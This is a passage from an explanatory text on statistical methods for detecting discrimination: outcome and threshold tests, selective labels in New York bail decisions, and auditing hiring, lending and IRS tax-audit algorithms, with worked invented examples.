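It is harder to check how much the results depend on the model's form. The fitted model reproduced search rates almost exactly and hit rates to within about 3 percentage points, but the example of the red and blue drivers shows that a model can fit the data well with the wrong thresholds. Goel, who helped devise the threshold test, later wrote with Gaebler that it is sensitive to the exact form of the model.

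### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler rule that uses both raw decision rates and raw success rates. An analyst concludes that a bank discriminated against a group only if the bank approved the group less often and the group's borrowers repaid more often. For searches, the analyst concludes that officers discriminated only if they searched the group more often and found contraband less often. If only one of the two conditions holds, the result is inconclusive.

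For the invented bank, the rule correctly detects discrimination against group B when B faces a 90 per cent cut-off. It is inconclusive when both groups face the same cut-off, which is the right answer. It is also inconclusive when the bank lends to everyone in group A, so it misses a real double standard in that case.

Agreement between two unreliable tests is normally weak evidence, since both could be wrong. Gaebler and Goel proved that they cannot both be wrong in the same direction if risk has the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let R be a person's chance of repaying given everything the lender knew, and let f₁(r) and f₀(r) be the densities of R in groups 1 and 0, meaning how common each level of risk is. The property requires the ratio

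f₁(r) / f₀(r)

to move in only one direction as r increases. In other words, as we go from the least to the most promising applicants, group 1's share of them must either keep rising or keep falling, though it may stay level in places. The invented bank passes: group A makes up 33 per cent of applicants with a 30 per cent chance of repaying, 44 per cent of those with a 60 per cent chance, and 80 per cent of those with a 90 per cent chance.

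Write D = 1 for a loan, Y = 1 for repayment and t₁ and t₀ for the two thresholds. The theorem assumes that both groups receive some loans and that every level of risk occurs in each. If

- Pr(D = 1 | G = 1) < Pr(D = 1 | G = 0), and
- Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 1) > Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 0),

then t₁ > t₀, so the bank held group 1 to a higher standard.

Gaebler and Goel, in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove this by supposing the opposite, that the bank was no stricter with group 1 (t₁ ≤ t₀), and showing that the two comparisons can't both point to discrimination against it. There are two cases:

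- **Group 1 is the safer group on average.** The property then guarantees that at least as large a share of group 1 lies above any given cut-off. An equal or lower threshold keeps its approval rate at least as high as group 0's, so the benchmark test cannot point to discrimination against group 1.
- **Group 1 is the less safe group on average.** The property guarantees that its members above any given cut-off are also no safer, on average, than group 0's. Lowering its threshold adds weaker borrowers and can only reduce its repayment rate, so the outcome test cannot point to discrimination against group 1.

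The analyst doesn't need to know which case applies. A more general version of the theorem covers outcomes such as the amount repaid. It also covers lenders whose willingness to lend rises gradually with the chance of repayment, provided they respond to risk in a similar way for both groups.

### When the assumption fails

Gaebler and Goel also give an example in which the robust test is wrong. A bank lends to everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. It approves 50 per cent of applicants in a red group and 38 per cent in a blue group. Among approved applicants, 62 per cent of the red group and 67 per cent of the blue group repay. The blue group's lower approval rate and higher repayment rate both point to discrimination against it, but the bank does not discriminate, since it applies the same threshold to everyone.

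This happens because the blue group's chances of repaying are more spread out, so the share of applicants who are blue falls and then rises as the chance of repaying increases. Loan officers can therefore tell good applicants from bad ones more easily in the blue group. A real lender could face this situation if, for example, one group has long credit histories and the other has almost none.

Gaebler and Goel checked how often the assumption holds by estimating risk in four sets of records: applications to an online lender, defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, pedestrian stops in New York, and law students who later took the bar exam. In each set, they compared Black and Hispanic people with white people. Each group's share of the people at a given risk level generally rose or fell steadily as risk increased, with some small reversals.

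They then simulated decisions using these estimates, varying the thresholds for Black and white people across the whole range. When the robust test indicated discrimination, it nearly always identified the group that was discriminated against. The standard outcome test often identified the favoured group instead. It also indicated discrimination in many runs where there was none.

These results are encouraging, but they use risk estimated from recorded covariates, while the theorem concerns risk given everything the decision-maker knew. If a loan officer learns much more from interviews with one group than with the other, the assumption could appear to hold in the recorded data but fail for the true risks.

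### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops in 2022 by 56 California law enforcement agencies, each with at least 1,000 stops of Black, Hispanic and white people. They excluded consensual encounters, stops in schools, and stops based on a known warrant or the person's probation or parole status.

The test indicated that 33 of the 56 agencies discriminated against Black people and 32 against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. If the signs of the two differences were random, the test would indicate discrimination against a given minority at only about 14 agencies, and against white people at another 14.

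In about a third of agencies, searches of white people found contraband less often than searches of Black people. An analyst with only the hit rates would conclude that those agencies discriminated against white people. Gaebler and Goel consider that conclusion implausible given earlier research on policing, and take it as a sign that the standard test is unreliable. The simulations are better evidence of the test's unreliability because they don't depend on what researchers expected to find.

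Nobody can check the key assumption directly in the California data, because officers recorded many details only when they searched. Gaebler and Goel rely on the New York stops as the closest comparison, but it is imperfect because the New York records cover pedestrians and the California records are mostly vehicle stops. The study also covers only the decision to search, not the decision to stop someone.

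### Choosing a test

The choice depends mainly on what the records contain:

| Available records | Suitable test | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates by group, but no decision rates | None; obtain the decision rates first | – |
| Decision and success rates by group | Robust outcome test | Risk is about equally easy to judge in each group |
| The same rates for several groups and many departments | Threshold test, alongside the robust test | The curves have the assumed shape, and race and department effects combine as assumed |
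| Detailed covariates and outcomes for each person | Risk-adjusted regression | Estimated risk is close to true risk |

Where courts or agencies assign cases to decision-makers more or less at random, analysts can also estimate outcomes for people at the margin.

All of these tests need accurately recorded outcomes. With small samples, the robust test must also allow for chance. An agency that searched 5 per cent of 1,000 people would have only 50 searches from which to calculate a hit rate. Gaebler and Goel suggest testing each of the two differences separately and reporting the larger p-value, so that the result is statistically significant only if both differences are.

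The robust test shows which group a double standard disadvantages, but not how large the double standard is. To estimate its size, an analyst has to accept the stronger assumptions of the threshold test or collect the data for a regression.

### What an inconclusive result means

An inconclusive result does not show that the groups were treated equally. Inconclusive results are especially likely when the groups differ greatly in average risk, because the safer group then tends to have both a higher approval rate and a higher repayment rate, even under a moderate double standard. In the simulations, they were most common with the law school data.

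A real gap can exist even when a test for it is inconclusive. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 papers with borderline review scores at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where a senior reviewer, called an area chair, decides whether to accept such papers. Among papers with equal scores, those with no author from a top-25 computer science institution had acceptance rates 0.5 percentage points lower in one part of the data and 1.6 points lower in the other. These gaps did not pass a stricter check against chance, but a 2.8-point gap at the 2026 conference did.

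If area chairs had held these papers to a higher bar, the accepted ones should have done better afterwards. Instead, they received fewer citations than accepted papers with the same scores from prestigious institutions. The two comparisons therefore disagree, and Ibrahim and colleagues report no evidence of a higher bar. But citations are a doubtful measure of quality here because well-known institutions attract attention to their papers. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, but this may not remove the whole advantage.

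The comparisons also disagreed, in the opposite direction, for authors outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Their accepted papers received more citations, which would count as discrimination against them under the standard outcome test. Yet area chairs accepted their papers slightly more often than other papers with equal scores.

The institutional gap was 3.4 points among papers already posted online under the authors' names and 0.2 points among the rest. One explanation is that area chairs recognised the authors and treated their institution as a sign of quality. If institution is an accurate sign of quality, this practice creates no double standard in Becker's sense, and an outcome test may not detect it. The practice would still defeat the purpose of ICLR's double-blind review, which is to keep authors' identities out of the decision.

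## When outcomes are recorded only for some people

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision is supposed to rest on a prediction of whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or, in most American states, commit another crime. The court eventually learns the answer, but only for defendants the judge releases. Bail records therefore have the same gap as the invented bank's table of loans. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as an example.

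The missing outcomes make it hard to tell whether judges treat similar defendants alike. An analyst could estimate detained defendants' risk from the outcomes of released defendants, as Jung and colleagues did with frisks. But if judges act on information that isn't in the file, detained defendants could be more dangerous than released defendants with the same record, and the difference could be larger in one group than in another.

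### Lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign judges to cases by rota, so analysts can learn about the people some judges detain. Over many cases, two judges who work the same shifts see a similar mix of defendants. If one releases 90 per cent and the other 60 per cent, the lenient judge must be releasing many people the strict one would have detained, and the court records what those people do after release.

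A judge who released everyone would reveal the whole group's rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. No judge does this, so the analyst has to extrapolate from those who come closest. Here are three invented judges:

| Judge | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 20% |
| Moderate | 75% | 23% |
| Lenient | 90% | 26% |

Misconduct rises with leniency because the more lenient judges release riskier people. The misconduct rate goes up 3 percentage points for every 15-point increase in the release rate, so extending that trend in a straight line gives a rate of 28 per cent if everyone were released.

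### From misconduct rates to release rates

The analyst can now work out how often judges release people who would commit misconduct, and how often they release people who would not. Let D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, M be 1 if the defendant would commit misconduct on release, and μ be the extrapolated rate for the group. Bayes' rule gives

Pr(D = 1 | M = 1) = Pr(M = 1 | D = 1) × Pr(D = 1) / μ

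Pr(D = 1 | M = 0) = Pr(M = 0 | D = 1) × Pr(D = 1) / (1 − μ).

Everything on the right except μ comes straight from the records. Take two invented groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 80% | 70% |
| Misconduct among those released | 20% | 20% |
| Extrapolated rate at full release | 25% | 28% |
| Would-be offenders released | 64% | 50% |
| Other defendants released | 85% | 78% |

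Of every 100 defendants in group 1, 25 would offend if released. Judges release 80 of the 100, including 16 of those 25 (64 per cent) and 64 of the other 75 (85 per cent). Both percentages are lower in group 2. An outcome test would not detect this difference, because released defendants offend at the same rate in both groups.

The analyst then averages the two gaps, weighting each by that type of defendant's share of the two groups combined. If the groups are equally large, 26.5 per cent of all defendants are would-be offenders, and the average gap is 0.735 × 7.6 + 0.265 × 14 = 9.3 points. The raw gap in release rates was 10 points, so differences in misconduct explain only about 0.7 points of it.

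### Bail decisions in New York City

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) applied this method to New York, where a supervising judge in each county courthouse draws up the rota. The study began with 1.46 million arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013. Removing cases that ended at the first hearing and several smaller categories left 595,186 cases involving 367,434 defendants and 268 judges.

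The judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants and 69.5 per cent of Black defendants. The 7.2-point gap fell to 6.8 points when Arnold and colleagues compared cases from the same courtroom, type of shift and month. Among released defendants, 26.6 per cent of the white group and 33.2 per cent of the Black group committed misconduct. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that these rates would be 34.6 and 43.6 per cent if every defendant were released.

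Applying Bayes' rule to the citywide rates suggests that judges released about 59 per cent of white defendants who would have offended if released and 53 per cent of Black ones. Among defendants who would not have offended, they released about 86 per cent of the white group and 82 per cent of the Black group. Arnold and colleagues, who also adjusted for court and time, estimate the average gap at 4.2 points, or 62 per cent of the 6.8-point disparity. They attribute the remaining 38 per cent to differences in misconduct. The 62 per cent figure is their most cautious estimate and comes from a flexible curve that gives most weight to the judges nearest full release. A straight line and a quadratic curve both produce a figure of 79 per cent.

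By the same cautious estimate, 87 per cent of judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so the gap was not due to just a few judges. Judges with large gaps in the first half of their cases also tended to have large gaps in the second half.

Adjusting for criminal history and type of charge as well would have reduced the 4.2 points to 3.5. Arnold and colleagues regard this reduction as included-variable bias. They have already accounted for misconduct itself, so if a criminal record still lowers someone's chance of release, that effect is part of what they want to measure.

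### A gap without a double standard

Arnold and colleagues compare people within two groups, those who would commit misconduct and those who would not. Risk-adjusted regression instead compares people with the same chance of committing misconduct. The two approaches can disagree even when every estimate is accurate.

The invented bank lent to everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. In group A, 66 of the 100 applicants would have repaid, and the bank lent to 60 of them, or 91 per cent. In group B, 51 would have repaid, and the bank lent to 39 of them, or 76 per cent. Applicants who would have repaid were less likely to get a loan if they were in group B, although the bank applied the same cut-off to everyone. More of them had a middling or poor estimated chance of repaying, and the bank couldn't tell them apart from the people who would default.

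Arnold and colleagues deliberately count gaps of this kind, which are not discrimination in Becker's sense, because they want to measure disparate impact whatever its source. They argue that preventing misconduct is the only legitimate aim of a bail decision, so a system needs justification if it more often jails defendants from one group who would not commit misconduct. They think such a gap would probably be necessary to win a disparate-impact case, but perhaps not sufficient. The 62 per cent therefore should not be read as the share of the disparity caused by prejudiced judges.

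### Biased judgement and statistical discrimination

Arnold and colleagues looked for a double standard by adding a model of how judges decide. Like the employers in Phelps's model, each judge estimates a person's chance of misconduct by combining a noisy signal about the person with the group average, then releases anyone whose estimate is below a threshold. Racial bias means using a lower threshold for Black defendants, whether out of dislike or because of a false belief. Statistical discrimination arises when the thresholds are equal but the groups differ in their average misconduct or in how informative the signals are.

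The fitted model contains both. Among defendants on the borderline of release, 65.1 per cent of white defendants would commit misconduct, compared with 57.6 per cent of Black defendants, so judges accepted more risk from white defendants. This 7.5-point difference has a standard error of 3.8 points, which puts it close to the threshold for statistical significance. In the model, average misconduct is also 5 points higher for Black defendants, and the signals about them are about 30 per cent less precise.

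It would be natural to ask what share of the gap each cause explains, but Arnold and colleagues give no such split. They simulate what would happen if a cause disappeared, either by changing how judges treat Black defendants or by changing how they treat white defendants:

| Simulated change | Gap after changing treatment of Black defendants | Gap after changing treatment of white defendants |
|---|---|---|
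| None | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| No racial bias | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Equally precise signals | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| Both | 3.9 | 6.2 |

A negative figure means judges would release white defendants less often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Removing bias reverses the gap because the imprecise signals make judges more likely to release Black defendants. A judge with little information about a defendant relies more on the group average, and the average defendant of either race is safe enough to release.

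The causes also interact, so any percentage split between them would depend on which one the analyst removed first. In the middle column, removing bias lowers the gap by 8.9 points if the signals stay as they are, but by 5.6 points if the signals are first made equally precise.

### Judges' errors

A judge who holds every group to the same standard can still detain the wrong people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) looked for such errors in 554,689 New York cases from the same five years. They trained a model on released defendants to predict missed court dates, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The model used the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

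Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and 56 per cent of those they released missed a court date. Judges might have done this deliberately, because they considered jail so harmful that they reserved it for even more extreme cases. If so, stricter judges should differ from lenient ones mainly in detaining more of the riskiest defendants.

The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. These stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third came from there. The rest were lower-risk people from across the range of risk.

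Kleinberg and colleagues then compared the judges with the model in a way that avoids the missing outcomes:

1. Start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, all of whom have recorded outcomes.
2. Detain the riskiest of them, according to the model, until the release rate matches that of the stricter judges.
3. Compare the remaining missed court dates with those in the stricter judges' own cases.

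The second most lenient fifth of judges had a detention rate 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth, and 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. With the same increase in detention, the model would have cut missed court dates by 20.1 per cent. It could have matched the judges' 9.9 per cent cut by raising detention by 2.8 points.

The comparison could overstate the model's performance if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants in person, since the model starts from the people they released. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on defendants whom the lenient judges released and applying it to those whom stricter judges released. Its predictions were about right, which suggests that the lenient judges had no special skill.

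The effect of letting the model make every decision is harder to estimate, because the model would release some people whom judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the model could cut missed court dates by about 25 per cent at the judges' release rate, or cut detention by about 42 per cent with no more missed dates. They also tested a worst case in which everyone detained by the most lenient judges would have missed court. In that case, 58 per cent of the first gain and 44 per cent of the second remained.

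A second model, trained to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, also did better than the judges. It reproduces the judges' usual response to the information in the file and leaves out whatever else influenced them. On average, the things judges noticed beyond the file therefore made their decisions worse. At least for bail in New York, this result weakens the common defence that decision-makers had good unrecorded reasons for a disparity.

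Although the model predicted better than the judges, it would have raised the share of Black and Hispanic people among those detained from 88.9 to 90.1 per cent. The share fell only in versions that Kleinberg and colleagues had constrained to lower it, though they call the algorithm "a force for racial equity".

### Whether the assumptions hold

The method assumes that cases are randomly assigned to judges. If lenient judges tended to get easier cases, extrapolating from them would understate misconduct. Arnold and colleagues tested whether defendants' characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was. They found little evidence that they did, although the evidence was stronger for Black defendants (p = 0.10) than for white defendants (p = 0.30). The method also assumes that a judge affects misconduct only through the decision to release, which no test can establish.

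The adjustment for court and time is a weaker point. The main analysis assumes that courtrooms and periods shift every judge's release rates in the same way. When Arnold and colleagues relaxed this assumption by borough and over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

**The reach of the extrapolation.** Some judges had adjusted release rates above 90 per cent, so the curve extends only a fairly short way beyond the data. But that stretch covers the defendants whom even lenient judges refused to release. Arnold and colleagues tested the extrapolation on the misconduct predicted from a defendant's file, which they could calculate for everyone. Extrapolating from released defendants gave almost the right average for each race, though the true white average fell just outside the margin of error. The test doesn't cover traits missing from the file.

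They also calculated how wrong the curve would have to be for the gap to disappear. If the white rate at full release is 34.6 per cent, the Black rate would have to be 51.6 per cent rather than the estimated 43.6. The difference between the two rates would then be 17 points, almost twice the estimated 9.

**Rearrest as a measure of misconduct.** A new arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. If officers arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the records overstate those defendants' misconduct, too much of the release gap looks justified, and the unjustified gap is larger than 4.2 points. Arnold and colleagues got similar results using missed court dates alone, which is reassuring because those records are less affected by this problem. Missed court dates are also the measure that fits New York law.

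Even a perfect measure of misconduct would not correct for conditions outside the courtroom. Heavier policing or discrimination in housing and jobs may make some defendants more likely to miss court or be arrested. Arnold and colleagues hold these conditions fixed and measure only the discrimination that the bail decision adds.

### Bounds without an extrapolation

Many institutions have no rota of lenient and strict decision-makers, but an analyst can still work out the range of offending rates consistent with the records. In the invented group 2, judges released 70 per cent of defendants, and 14 per cent of all defendants were released and then offended. If everyone had been released, the group's offending rate would have been between 14 per cent, if none of the detained 30 per cent had offended, and 44 per cent, if all of them had.

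The same arithmetic for New York gives a range of 20.4 to 43.7 per cent for white defendants and 23.1 to 53.6 per cent for Black defendants. These ranges are too wide to exclude a gap of zero. The ranges are narrower for lenient judges, even if the analyst fits no curve, because these judges leave fewer outcomes unknown. Arnold and colleagues put the gap between 2 and 9 percentage points using judges who release 80 per cent of defendants, and between 4 and 7 points using judges who release 90 per cent.

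Bounds can also help to answer a different legal question, whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions. They record three things about each algorithm: its error rate in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other can improve one of the three without making another worse. The gap in decisions is known, but the error rates depend on the missing outcomes. For people with covariates x in group g, the unknown quantity is

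λ_g(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g, outcome not recorded),

which could be anything from 0 to 1.

Checking every possible λ is impractical, but Liu and colleagues show that it is enough to check the case in which the existing algorithm is right about every person whose outcome is missing. This assumption is the least favorable to a rival algorithm. If the rival still has lower error rates in both groups and no larger gap in decisions between them, it is better than the existing algorithm whatever the missing outcomes are.

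Suppose a lender tests its algorithm on old records from its loan officers. The algorithm refuses all 100 applicants of a certain type. The officers had turned away 20 of them and lent to the other 80, of whom 65 repaid. In the case most favourable to the algorithm, all 20 would have defaulted. Refusing everyone is then wrong 65 times, while lending to everyone is wrong 35 times (15 known defaults and 20 assumed ones). Another algorithm that lends to these applicants therefore makes fewer mistakes, whether or not the 20 would have repaid. If the same is true within each group, and lending to them does not widen the gap in approvals, the lender has a better alternative.

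If the officers had lent to only 50 of the 100 applicants and 40 had repaid, the records would not show whether the other 50 would have repaid. If all 50 would have defaulted, refusing everyone would be wrong 40 times and lending to everyone would be wrong 60 times. The existing algorithm might then be the best available, and the analyst could not show otherwise.

When a better rival exists, Liu and colleagues give a formula for the one with the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy. The result covers only this way of measuring errors and fairness, and it treats a wrongful refusal as no worse than a bad loan. It also requires recorded successes and failures for every type of applicant, so it cannot be used where past decision-makers refused everyone of a certain type. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied it to real decisions.

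Analysts who will accept some assumptions about how past decision-makers chose can get narrower answers. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2025 framework by Rambachan and colleagues bounds an algorithm's performance under a range of such assumptions. The strongest is that, among people with the same recorded covariates, the choice was unrelated to the outcome. Under that assumption, Liu and colleagues can estimate the whole frontier exactly by giving extra weight to people with recorded outcomes who resemble those without. But the assumption fails if a judge or loan officer learned anything useful in person.

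## Auditing an algorithm: what can be asked of it and what must be kept

The tests so far reconstruct a human decision from the outside. When a model makes the decision, an investigator can also run it again with different inputs and examine the choices made in building it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and three of the New York bail study's researchers argue that this can make discrimination easier to prove.

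*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts with the problem that the usual evidence shows little about any one decision. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers in Boston and Chicago invented résumés that were identical except for the name. Those with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more calls from employers. This proves that some of the employers discriminated, but a rejected applicant can't use it to show what a particular employer did. A regression on a single firm's records may not help either. If the firm has filled a job ten times in five years and 20 qualifications might matter, there are too few cases to compare. Managers could explain their decisions, but they may lie or not know why they preferred someone.

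### What a developer has to write down

Kleinberg and colleagues separate two algorithms that people tend to run together. The screener scores each applicant. The trainer is the procedure that produces the screener from past cases. A developer can't build a trainer without settling three things:

- the objective, meaning the outcome that the model will predict
- the candidate inputs, meaning the facts about each person that the model may use
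- the training procedure, including the past cases it learns from.

A police chief can say that the department wants "good officers" without defining the term, but a developer has to choose a measure for the model to predict. A model that predicts arrests will favour different recruits from one that predicts rapport with residents, and an investigator can ask whether the choice was reasonable. Suppose a firm trains its model to predict punctuality, which happens to favour men, and says it values punctuality most. An investigator can check years of performance reviews and promotions to see whether the firm ever treated punctuality as that important.

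The investigator can also test the screener to answer questions that no manager could answer reliably, such as whether a rejected applicant would have been accepted if they had had a diploma. This doesn't require understanding the code. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading it, but anyone with access can run it on as many real or invented applicants as they like.

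In a disparate-impact case, the same access helps a court assess the employer's defence. Suppose one model selects workers who are 1 per cent more productive than those another model selects, but selects 10 per cent fewer minority applicants. The court would have both figures, but would still have to decide whether the extra productivity justifies hiring fewer minority applicants.

In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), a shorter version of the argument, Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms as currently used can increase the risk of discrimination. They argue that detection becomes easier only if the law makes developers keep the records and hand them over.

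### Dividing a disparity among the choices

Kleinberg and colleagues give a formula for dividing a gap in scores among the developer's choices. Let x be a full description of an applicant and f(x) the applicant's true productivity. Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups that fit the description. For any score v, the gap between the groups' averages is

D(v) = Σₓ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x).

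The developer never has f or the whole of x. The developer chooses an outcome measure g, records a limited set of inputs r(x), looks for a rule h that predicts the outcome from those inputs, and ends up with a trained approximation t. The gap in the model's scores is then

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)],

where t∘r means the score that t gives to the recorded inputs. Here is an invented hiring model:

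| Quantity | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity (f) | 60 | 58 | 2 | 2 |
| Managers' ratings, used as the outcome (g) | 62 | 56 | 6 | 4 |
| Best prediction from the recorded inputs (h∘r) | 63 | 55 | 8 | 2 |
| The trained model's score (t∘r) | 63 | 54 | 9 | 1 |

Four of the nine points come from using managers' ratings, which understate the disadvantaged group's work. Two more come from inputs that leave out relevant information. For example, the firm may have recorded which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there, so strong students from weak schools looked like their classmates. One point comes from training, perhaps because the past cases included few people from the disadvantaged group. The remaining two points reflect a real difference in productivity, which may result from unequal schooling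 or other discrimination outside the firm.

The formula always adds up because each term cancels part of the next, so it is a good checklist but not a method of estimation. Nobody observes true productivity, so an auditor can only compare the chosen outcome with other imperfect measures. The formula also describes average scores, and a small gap in averages can become a large gap in hiring if the firm accepts only the top few per cent.

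### Secrecy, missing records and overrides

Public agencies often buy their models from companies that treat how the models work as a trade secret. In an American lawsuit, a judge can let the other side's expert examine this information without making it public, but a rejected applicant who hasn't sued can't get access this way. Some companies might let an outsider run the model without seeing how they built it. The outsider could then measure a gap between groups and find out which inputs affect it, but couldn't tell whether the model's objective or its training data produced the gap.

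In other cases the records don't exist. Systems for web search and online advertising retrain constantly on new data, and their operators may not save enough to reconstruct the model that made a particular decision. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that regulators have imposed heavy record-keeping before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. So such a rule is possible, though its cost for a small employer would need separate study.

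People can also override the model. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, and a manager adds ten rejected applicants from group A and two from group B. The groups then get 60 and 52 interviews, but an audit of the model alone would find no gap. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a log can show exactly when someone departed from the model's advice. The log can't show the person's reasons, so overrides need the same tests as any other human decision. A risk-adjusted regression can use the model's score as its measure of risk if the score is accurate for both groups.

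An organisation that wants its model to be auditable should therefore keep:

- the training data for each version of the model, and a note of how the developer selected the cases
- the outcome measure, with any alternatives the developer considered
- every input offered to the training procedure, including those it dropped
- the training code, its settings and each finished version of the model
- each person's inputs, score, final decision, any override and later outcome
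- each person's group, or enough information to estimate it.

### The steps of an audit

1. **Obtain the records.** Check that the saved model reproduces the scores people actually received. If it doesn't, the audit is examining a different model from the one that made the decisions.

2. **Name the comparison.** Decide which groups, which decision and which measure of deservingness the audit will use before looking at the results. A gap in raw selection rates, a gap at equal risk and a change in one person's score when only their race changes answer different questions.

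3. **Rerun the model with changed inputs.** Change one input at a time, then plausible combinations, and count how many decisions change. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest testing the trainer on invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting screener still strongly favours white applicants, someone may have hidden a penalty in the code.

4. **Compare errors and calibration by group.** A score is calibrated if, among people given a 60 per cent chance of success, about 60 per cent succeed in every group. If 72 per cent of group B succeed at that score, the model underrates group B. The auditor should also compare how often the model rejects people who would have succeeded and accepts people who fail. These error rates can differ even when one cut-off applies to accurate estimates, as they did for the invented bank, so a gap in them doesn't prove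 a double standard.

5. **Trace the disparity to its source.** Retrain the model with another outcome measure, then with fuller inputs, then with a different set of past cases, and record the gap after each change. The order can affect how much of the gap each choice seems to explain, so the auditor should report it.

A model can pass a calibration test and still be unfair to people it could have judged more accurately. A lender that scores applicants only by postcode may correctly predict the average repayment rate for both groups in each postcode, yet refuse reliable borrowers who live where that rate is low. The remedy is to retrain the model with the information the lender ignored and see whether its predictions improve. Step 4 also requires outcomes for people the model rejected, so the selective-labels problem arises again. If the organisation has a random sample of cases decided without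 the model, that sample solves the problem.

### Changing race in a model that doesn't use it

An obvious test for step 3, changing the recorded race to see whether the score changes, is uninformative if race is not an input. The score can't change, however the model treats different groups.

Suppose a lender approves every applicant from the north of a city and refuses every applicant from the south. Of 100 white applicants, 80 live in the north, compared with 30 of 100 Black applicants.

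| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80% | 30% |
| Decisions that change when the auditor changes only race | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions that change when the auditor changes only the district | 100 | 100 |

The test on race correctly shows that the model doesn't use that column, but it misses a 50-point gap in approvals. Joe Collier's test at St George's worked because the program based its penalty on surname and birthplace, and the administrator could change both.

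The auditor of a race-blind model should start with outcomes by group and then look for the inputs that produce the gap. Checking how well the inputs together predict race also helps, since several weak predictors can be strong in combination. Removing a suspect input without retraining the model is not enough, and even a retrained model may rely on something correlated with that input. Kleinberg and colleagues consider such proxies more obviously relevant to disparate impact than to disparate treatment, but they count it as disparate treatment if a model favours white salespeople because customers prefer to buy from them, even if the developer never gave the model race as an input.

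### A study of American tax audits

One study has followed most of these steps for a model that affects millions of people. The American tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), doesn't collect taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) still found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

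The researchers used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits. They also had nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014, which the IRS had conducted on a stratified random sample of taxpayers. The research audits show what auditors would find among people the ordinary process might never select.

#### Estimating race from names and addresses

The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method multiplies the evidence together:

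odds of being Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio.

Each ratio compares how common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people with how common it is among everyone else. If 12 per cent of the population is Black and the three ratios are 2, 3 and 4, the odds that a person is Black are (12/88) × 24, or about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77 per cent. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. They probably are related, but the researchers got similar results using neighbourhood alone.

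Treating the estimated probability that a taxpayer is Black as the taxpayer's actual race can distort the measured gap in audit rates. Elzayn and colleagues therefore calculated two estimates of the gap. Let b be the estimated probability that a taxpayer is Black, B be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and Y be 1 if the IRS audited the return.

The weighted estimate counts a taxpayer with b = 0.7 as 70 per cent of a Black taxpayer and 30 per cent of a non-Black one. It tends to understate the gap here. Suppose two people have b = 0.5, and one is Black and was audited, while the other is not Black and was not audited. Each counts half towards both groups, so the estimate shows no difference between the groups. The regression estimate is the slope of a line relating Y to b. It tends to overstate the gap, because people with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes on average, which may raise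 their audit rate for reasons other than race.

In large samples, the two estimates equal

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The true gap lies between the estimates if both covariances are positive, meaning that Black taxpayers are audited more than others with the same b, and that audits rise with b among people of the same race. Elzayn and colleagues checked both conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which state each voter's race. Both held, and voter records from six other states gave similar results. Without these conditions, the bounds can't establish even which group the IRS audits more.

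#### The size of the gap

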